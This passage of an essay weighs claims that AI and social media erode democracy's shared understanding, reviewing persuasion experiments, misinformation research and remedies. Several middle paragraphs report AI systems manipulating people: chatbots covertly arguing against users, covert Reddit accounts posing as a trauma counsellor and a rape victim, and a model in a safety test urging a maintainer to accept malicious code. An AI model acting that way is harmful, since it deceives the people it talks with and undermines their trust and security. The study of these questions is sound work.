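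Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, is more worried about voters who say "I'm not going to believe anything". Schmachtenberger calls this attitude epistemic nihilism, and it could grow even if no AI ad persuaded anyone. Ridout describes it as a temptation for voters, and the midterm spending figures don't measure how many gave in to it.

### AlphaPersuade

The third forecast takes its name from AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Raskin imagined two AIs, each with a secret topic, competing to make the other say positive things about its own topic. After millions of rounds, he said, the winner would be "better than any known human at persuasion". He thought this was already possible in 2023.

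Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) have since tested AI against expert human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. In the main test, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. All the human persuaders except the ordinary online workers could win up to £1,000, and the debaters helped to choose the issues and had three weeks' notice. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

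| Human persuaders | Number | Points moved | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching on the AI | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual debater, canvasser or online worker was reliably better than the AI. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a conversation with the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a professional fundraiser. Raskin's forecast therefore came true for text conversations about three years after he made it.

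He was wrong about how it would happen. Ordinary commercial models persuaded people when told to supply plenty of information, without needing a secret game. The debaters averaged 54 words per message, while the AI averaged 294 and replied almost instantly. When Hackenburg's team made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI's advantage doesn't seem to come from tailoring arguments to the individual, which added little in an earlier experiment with more than 42,000 people, as Simon (2026) points out in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*.

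The best support for premise 6 is that participants' sense that a partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no relation to how many of the partner's claims were false. False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones. This is the mismatch Schmachtenberger describes, between a listener with no time to check and a speaker who can produce 37 factual claims in one conversation.

Most of the effect wore off, however. When Hackenburg's team contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

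*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested conditions closer to everyday use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation shifted it by 21.

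Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. This is more reassuring about political campaigns, which have to find willing listeners, than about the companies that own the chatbots. If 100 million people used a chatbot that consistently leans one way on a policy, a shift of 1 point would change a million minds. If 2 million of them agreed to an open debate instead, a shift of 21 points would change 420,000. This calculation assumes that the 1-point effect is real, though it is near the limit of what a study of this size can detect, and that rival chatbots don't lean the other way. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that influence could pass to whoever builds and controls the models.

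Telling people that they are talking to a machine may not protect them from being persuaded by it. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were chatting with a person. Those who thought they were chatting with an AI argued back less, because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and were persuaded more. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that an AI label made little difference, but that warning people the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect on all 60 British policy issues in the study. A company that secretly biased its chatbot would leave that warning out.

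### Can AI improve understanding?

The same ability to produce relevant facts quickly can correct false beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand showed this in *Science* in 2024 with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant explained the theory and the evidence for it, and GPT-4 replied to those points over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was still down two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and found one misleading and none false.

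This counts against the bleakest version of Schmachtenberger's argument, in which people are so entrenched in their views that evidence can't reach them. Many of them had apparently never met anyone with the patience and knowledge to answer their actual reasons. But the method doesn't favour the truth by itself. In a follow-up with 2,724 Americans, Costello and other colleagues told an AI to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about, and it was about equally persuasive in both directions. Instructing it to use only accurate information greatly weakened the case for the conspiracy. The outcome therefore depends a good deal on instructions that users seldom see.

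In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters judge about 3,000 answers to ordinary news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31%, and 20% had major factual errors, some of them due to outdated information. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems fell to 37%, from 51% in a similar BBC test months earlier. Models have improved a great deal since, so these rates are probably too high for late 2026.

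Even a lower error rate could be a problem for the epistemic commons. When a newspaper makes a mistake, thousands of people read it, and a rival or an expert can correct it in public. An assistant's mistake may appear in one private conversation that nobody else sees. On the other hand, two political opponents who ask the same assistant may well get similar answers, which their feeds don't give them. The broadcasters' test did not compare the assistants with what people would otherwise have read.

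### The limit of attention

The main objection to premise 6 is that low demand, rather than a shortage of falsehoods, limited the spread of misinformation. Simon, Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that anyone who wanted false stories could already find plenty, and that most people saw few of them because they preferred familiar news sources. If so, making a thousand times as many will mostly produce stories that nobody reads.

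Evidence from campaigns fits this well. Tadepalli reports that when one campaign in 2026 used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% replied, and no more than a fifth of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or longer. Out of 100,000 voters, that is at most 340 people. Simon cites an estimate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 with traditional methods. At those rates, $10 million would persuade about 133,000 to 208,000 people instead of 100,000. That difference would be useful to a campaign, but most of the cost is in reaching voters, and campaigns that use AI still have to pay for that.

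Foreign propagandists using AI have also struggled to find an audience. In 2024 OpenAI described five covert operations that had used its models, and Tadepalli notes that none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some operators had used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But these were only the operations OpenAI caught, and successful ones may be harder to catch.

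In *Science* in 2026, Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues set out the best reply to the critics. They describe "swarms" of AI-run accounts, each with a lasting identity and a memory, that coordinate and adjust to whatever gets a response. These accounts can join groups where people are already talking, so they don't need to draw an audience to a false story. They can make a rare opinion look common, so that members change their minds or keep quiet because they think everyone else holds it. A swarm could also fill the web with text that later AI models are trained on.

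The critics' evidence doesn't answer this, because an experiment in which one chatbot argues with one person can't measure the effect of a false majority. The closest thing to a field test is an experiment that researchers at the University of Zurich ran without permission on Change My View, a Reddit forum for debate. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the tactics of the experiment's covert AI accounts, which posed as, among others, a trauma counsellor and a rape victim. The researchers' unpublished draft reported that the accounts changed people's minds at three to six times the human rate, and the forum's moderators learned of them only when the researchers told them. But people go to Change My View to have their opinions challenged, so the experiment didn't test the obstacle that the critics have in mind. Nobody has yet shown that a swarm shifted a whole public's opinion.

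The difficulty of getting people's attention protects a country better than it protects a particular person. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a review by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), mentions reports that state-linked groups used AI to invent job applicants and get them hired by Western companies. In one of the institute's own tests, a model tried to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. Each of these schemes needs to fool only a few people who are already listening. A reply rate of 1.7% is close to failure for a political campaign, but it gives a fraudster who texts 100,000 people 1,700 conversations to work with.

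## Whether democracy needs shared understanding and whether the remedies would restore it

Premise 1 concerns what a whole electorate must know. The Consilience Project's *Democracy and the Epistemic Commons* argues that because a democracy has no monarch or party committee to think for everyone, voters have to identify the important problems, choose people who can solve them and remove those who fail. The paper adds that people who don't know what their government is doing can't really consent to it, and may not notice a small group gathering power. It says Americans can no longer agree on basic facts about Covid-19, inequality or the climate, and that when false arguments often win, "democracy has essentially failed".

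Its historical evidence is thin. It attributes the failures or struggles of several democracies, including Weimar Germany, the Second Spanish Republic and Iraq, to the lack of a culture of reasoned debate. All three also suffered war, occupation or economic ruin, so we can learn little from them about what bad public debate does by itself.

### Problems too large to learn

Premise 3 makes the voter's task harder. In *Challenges to Making Sense of the 21st Century*, the Consilience Project borrows the word *hyperobject* from the philosopher Timothy Morton for problems such as climate change, which are too spread out in space and time for anyone to see whole. A fisherman whose grandfather knew the ocean by working on it now has to worry about acidity and microplastics, which scientists track with networks of sensors and don't fully understand. Nuclear waste stays dangerous for ten thousand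 to a million years, and no government has a plan for the whole period.

According to the Project, journalists simplify such subjects into one official account, and rivals then win an audience by pointing out the uncertainties the journalists left out. Some readers fall into epistemic nihilism and others into *epistemic hubris*, the belief that the science is settled and has a clear answer to everything. The Project recommends humility, by which it means acting on the best current evidence while still looking for mistakes.

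Yet voters have sometimes dealt well with a danger they could neither see nor explain. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and UN scientists now expect the layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state by about 2040. Few voters understood the chemistry. They needed to trust the right people, and could later judge the policy by its results. Climate change is harder largely because fossil fuels are worth far more to their owners and users than spray-can propellants were, and more learning would only partly remove that conflict of interest.

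Covid-19 shows that it can be deadly when people can't agree whom to trust. On Clearer Thinking's *The seductiveness of secular gurus (with Christopher Kavanagh)* (2026), the host, Spencer Greenberg, argued that some scientists knew masks probably worked but said otherwise, to save supplies for hospitals, and that this damaged trust in science. Kavanagh, a psychologist, replied that the public judges science by a few spokesmen and headlines. Jacob Wallace and colleagues studied deaths among registered voters in Florida and Ohio, and found that once all adults could get a vaccine, the excess death rate was 43% higher among Republicans than among Democrats. They didn't know which voters had been vaccinated, but their study is still some of the best evidence for premise 1.

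### Biased people reasoning together

A democracy may be able to decide well even if its citizens are biased and disagree. *No-Bullshit Democracy* (Farrell, 2023) presents this view in a letter written with Hugo Mercier and Melissa Schwartzberg. They respond to libertarians such as Jason Brennan, who would give ignorant voters less say, but their argument also bears on Schmachtenberger's. People are poor critics of their own side's arguments and much better critics of the other side's, so a mixed group can catch errors that its members would miss alone. People also don't simply follow the crowd. In Solomon Asch's experiments, some participants agreed with a group's obviously wrong answer, but hardly anyone did when they could answer in private.

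An experiment with a logic puzzle suggests how much discussion can help. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil asked students which of four cards they would have to turn over to test a rule. Only 9% of those working alone got it right, but 75% of groups of five or six did. If groups had succeeded only when they included someone who could have solved the puzzle alone, about 40% would have got it right (1 − 0.91⁵ is 38%, and 1 − 0.91⁶ is 43%), so discussion evidently did more than spread one member's answer. But the puzzle differs from most political questions, because anyone can recognise the right answer once they hear the reasons, and nobody loses money or status by accepting it.

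Agreement can also make a public less wise. Suppose 101 people vote on a question and each has a 55% chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If they all repeat a broadcaster who is right 55% of the time, the majority will also be right 55% of the time. But independence doesn't help when most people lean the wrong way. If each person has only a 45% chance of being right, an independent majority will be right about 16% of the time.

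To reason well, a group needs enough common ground to talk and enough disagreement to find mistakes, and communication gets worse as the group grows. Farrell and his colleagues don't claim that national politics meets these conditions. They want researchers to follow Elinor Ostrom's example. She disproved the claim that people always ruin shared resources such as pastures, then studied when they do and don't.

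Schmachtenberger therefore needs evidence that Americans no longer hear the other side's good arguments, or no longer respond to them, and that government has become worse as a result. Evidence that they disagree about facts is not enough. Farrell's side has to show that what works among people in a room can also work among millions who never meet. Neither has done so, though the experiments in which an AI talked people out of conspiracy theories suggest that many still respond to evidence. The claim of complete deadlock is also exaggerated. In 2020 Schmachtenberger said division was why America had struggled to repair its infrastructure since the 1950s. The next year Congress passed a $1.2 trillion infrastructure law with the votes of 19 Republican senators.

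### Has public understanding declined?

Schmachtenberger made that remark on The Jim Rutt Show, where he also said that America was at "peak bad sense-making". He and Rutt were comparing the present with the era of three television networks, which Rutt estimated gave 60% or 70% of Americans their news. But Rutt doesn't want that era back. He points out that the brilliant men around Presidents Kennedy and Johnson led the country into Vietnam, and he thinks they went largely unchecked because there was too much agreement.

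The record supports him. In August 1964 the House voted 416 to 0, and the Senate 88 to 2, to let Johnson use force after reports of two attacks on American ships, the second of which never happened. But the networks could also make the whole country face a fact. In March 1965 ABC interrupted a film to show police beating civil-rights marchers in Selma, and Johnson sent Congress a voting-rights bill within two weeks. Schmachtenberger doesn't want the old system back either, because he expects powerful people to corrupt any single authority on what is true.

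Trust in the media has fallen. Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S.* reports that between 68% and 72% of Americans expressed confidence in news reporting in the 1970s, compared with 53% in 1997 and 28% in 2025. The figure was back up to 33% by September 2026, according to Fischer's (2026) *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback*. Nearly half of the fall since the 1970s had therefore happened by 1997, years before Facebook existed. Trust in other institutions has fallen too. Saad's (2026) *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* puts average confidence in them below 30% for the fifth year running.

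These polls don't measure understanding very well. Saad (2026), in *U.S. Media Trust*, attributes the latest rise mainly to Republicans, whose trust went from 8% to 22% in a year. People's ability to judge evidence doesn't improve that fast, so their answers must partly reflect how they feel about current politics. Lower trust can also be justified, as it was for Americans who trusted official news less after 1964.

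Public knowledge has not fallen along with trust. The Pew Research Center found that it changed little overall between 1989 and 2007, though the share of Americans who could name the vice-president fell from 74% to 69%. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, the share who could name all three branches of government rose from 26% in 2016 to 70% in 2025. These questions are easy, and the answers don't show whether political opponents agree about the climate or the economy, but they are hard to reconcile with a general collapse.

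Most people also see little outright falsehood online. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviews the research and finds that exposure is low on average and concentrated in a small minority who want such material. David Rothschild, a co-author, says in Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) that it is "very, very rare" for people to visit YouTube for baking videos and end up at Nazi websites. Sharing is even more concentrated. Sahar Baribi-Bartov and colleagues found that 0.3% of the 664,391 American voters they studied on Twitter during the 2020 election shared 80% of the links to fake-news sites.

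Social media can inform people. In 2025 Sacha Altay, Emma Hoes and Magdalena Wojcieszak reported an experiment in which French and German participants followed two accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks. Compared with participants who followed accounts about subjects such as sport and cooking, those who followed news organisations learned more about current affairs, got better at telling true stories from false ones, and trusted the news more.

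This evidence doesn't answer the Project's point about misleading with facts, because counts of visits to fake-news sites leave out accurate but misleading stories published elsewhere. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated in 2024 that Facebook posts which raised doubts about Covid vaccines, but which fact-checkers had not flagged as false, reduced Americans' willingness to be vaccinated 46 times as much as flagged falsehoods did. One accurate newspaper headline, about a doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination, had about six times as many views as all the flagged posts together. Counts of site visits also leave out falsehoods from politicians. Most Republicans told pollsters that the 2020 election was stolen, and they could have heard that claim from the president on television.

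Researchers are still divided over how much misinformation threatens democracy. *Scientific American* cites a commentary in *Nature* that calls it a "bigger threat to democracy" than people think. *Misinformed about misinformation* adds that platforms have cut off researchers' access to data, particularly in the Global South, so the reassuring findings about misinformation may not apply where moderation is weakest.

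### Critics of the alarm

In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts companies' boasts about their products and turns them into warnings. He counted *The Social Dilemma* as an example. Later that year the journalist Joseph Bernstein argued in *Harper's* that advertising platforms need their clients to believe that online messages can control people, and that campaigners against disinformation help spread this belief. The criticism fits Schmachtenberger's claim that Facebook can know a user better than a spouse does, a claim that would help Facebook sell advertising.

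It doesn't refute premise 4, because some of the evidence comes from internal Facebook documents, which a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked and the *Wall Street Journal* reported on in 2021. In one of them, a Polish party's social media team estimated that a change in ranking had raised the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%. This was the party's own estimate, and it doesn't show whether voters changed their minds. But it suggests that ranking affects what politicians choose to say, which short experiments on readers can't detect.

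Other critics object to how the group around Schmachtenberger talks. In Decoding the Gurus' *Daniel Schmachtenberger, Jamie Wheal & Jordan Hall* (2022), Kavanagh and his co-host, Matthew Browne, criticized a conversation of two hours and forty minutes in which the three men tried to define sensemaking. The hosts compared the task to "trying to staple a jellyfish to a wall". On Clearer Thinking, Kavanagh described online gurus in general as using jargon and learned references that add nothing to the argument, and telling confused listeners to watch again and take notes. Listeners who can't follow will then blame themselves and defer to the speaker.

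This is a serious charge against people who want the public to think for itself. In their defence, Wheal answered his critics on Decoding the Gurus, and the hosts thanked him in the notes to that episode, *Guru Right to Reply with Jamie Wheal*. The Consilience Project's essays also define their terms. Vagueness doesn't make a claim false, but it makes errors harder to find. Schmachtenberger says he distrusts his own certainty, and more written work with citations would let others check his claims too.

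Alarm about misinformation may itself do harm. In 2024 Hoes and colleagues reported experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation all made people less likely to believe false claims, but also less likely to believe true ones. If 5 of every 100 stories a person reads are false, and a warning lowers belief in every story by 3 percentage points, the person will stop believing 19 true stories for each false one.

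The Consilience Project concedes a related danger in its essay on information war. An essay that finds propaganda everywhere helps any propagandist who wants people to suspect every source. The Project even asks whether readers should suspect its own text. It answers that education can teach people to tell good-faith communication from manipulation, and some evidence supports this. Andrew Guess and colleagues found in 2020 that Facebook's tips for spotting false news reduced Americans' belief in false headlines more than their belief in mainstream ones.

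### Education or new institutions?

Schmachtenberger's own remedy is education on a very large scale. According to the Center for Humane Technology's notes to his 2021 interview, he thinks the world is drifting towards either oppression, as in China's digital authoritarianism, or chaos, as in Western states that fail to control their markets. His *third attractor* is a future that avoids both, and he thinks only a comprehensively educated people, with technology designed to help them, can bring it about.

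Schmachtenberger wants a new "cultural enlightenment", in which people learn to notice slanted wording and selective statistics, control their emotions, and look for what is right in an opponent's view. On The Jim Rutt Show he argued that democracies have only ever emerged after such enlightenments. His example was Athens, which he said Aristotle's school and the Stoics had prepared for democracy. But Athens became a democracy around 508 BC, more than a century before Aristotle was born, and the Stoics appeared only after Macedon had suppressed that democracy. If anything, the history of Athens suggests that people can learn to argue well by governing themselves.

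Rutt doubts that education can bring everyone to the necessary level. He reads a great deal and still feels unqualified to decide many questions. He thinks institutions are easier to change than minds, and he favours *liquid democracy*, in which people can lend their vote on a subject to someone they trust and take it back at any time. He might lend his vote on defence to an uncle who was an Air Force colonel, but cast it himself in a decision about war in Iraq.

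Germany's Pirate Party tried delegated voting online. Christoph Carl Kling and colleagues found that a few members gathered many votes but mostly voted with the majority. Delegation reduces what voters have to learn, but they still have to judge whom to trust. Schmachtenberger replies that without an enlightenment we might as well start designing the autocracy we want, and that even modest resistance to manipulation would make a large difference.

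Schmachtenberger's remedy would require a public that can't agree on facts to agree first on how to teach people to do so. His answer, in a later conversation on The Jim Rutt Show, is that the Consilience Project can be a small catalyst for institutions that others build from below. So far there is little sign of this. According to its website, the project no longer publishes new articles "at a regular cadence".

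But repair can begin with a small group. In 2016 Ireland set up an assembly of 99 citizens, chosen largely at random, and asked it to consider abortion, which had divided the country for decades. The assembly heard experts and campaigners and recommended a change in the law, which 66% of voters approved in a 2018 referendum. Irish opinion was already moving in that direction, so the result wasn't due to the assembly alone. The process also needed a public willing to accept the result.

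### Changing what companies gain

The Center wants to change companies' incentives, which doesn't require better-educated users. In 2019 Harris told the US Senate that platforms have so much power over their users that they should owe them the kind of loyalty a lawyer owes a client. The Center has since argued that AI developers should be liable for defective products. It supported Megan Garcia, who sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed, and the parties settled in January 2026.

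Legal liability is an easier remedy to start than a cultural enlightenment because a court can act while the rest of the country is still arguing. But it works best when a particular person has suffered a particular injury. If a feed makes 100 million people slightly worse informed, none of them has much of a case. Addressing the damage to the epistemic commons, the Center's original concern, therefore requires regulation or a different design.

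Community Notes, on X, is a design that researchers have measured. Users write notes on misleading posts, and other users rate them as helpful or unhelpful. X doesn't simply count votes, because the larger camp would win. Its software fits this equation to the ratings:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's leaning × note's leaning)

The software infers the leanings from how people have rated other notes. If only one camp likes a note, the last term accounts for its support, and its helpfulness score stays low. If people from opposing camps like it, the score rises, and X shows the note once the score passes about 0.4.

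In 2025 Isaac Slaughter and colleagues published a study of about 40,000 posts for which users had proposed notes. They compared posts that received a public note with similar posts that didn't, and estimated that notes cut later reposts by about 46% and likes by about 44%. But over a post's whole life, notes cut reposts by less than 12%. These averages imply that roughly three-quarters of the reposts happened before the note appeared.

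Community Notes is slow, and the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found in 2025 that more than 90% of the notes X users submitted had never been shown. Many were probably poor, but the rule requiring agreement between opposing camps also holds back accurate notes that one camp rejects. Community Notes can therefore find agreement that already exists between opponents, but it works least well on the questions that most divide them.
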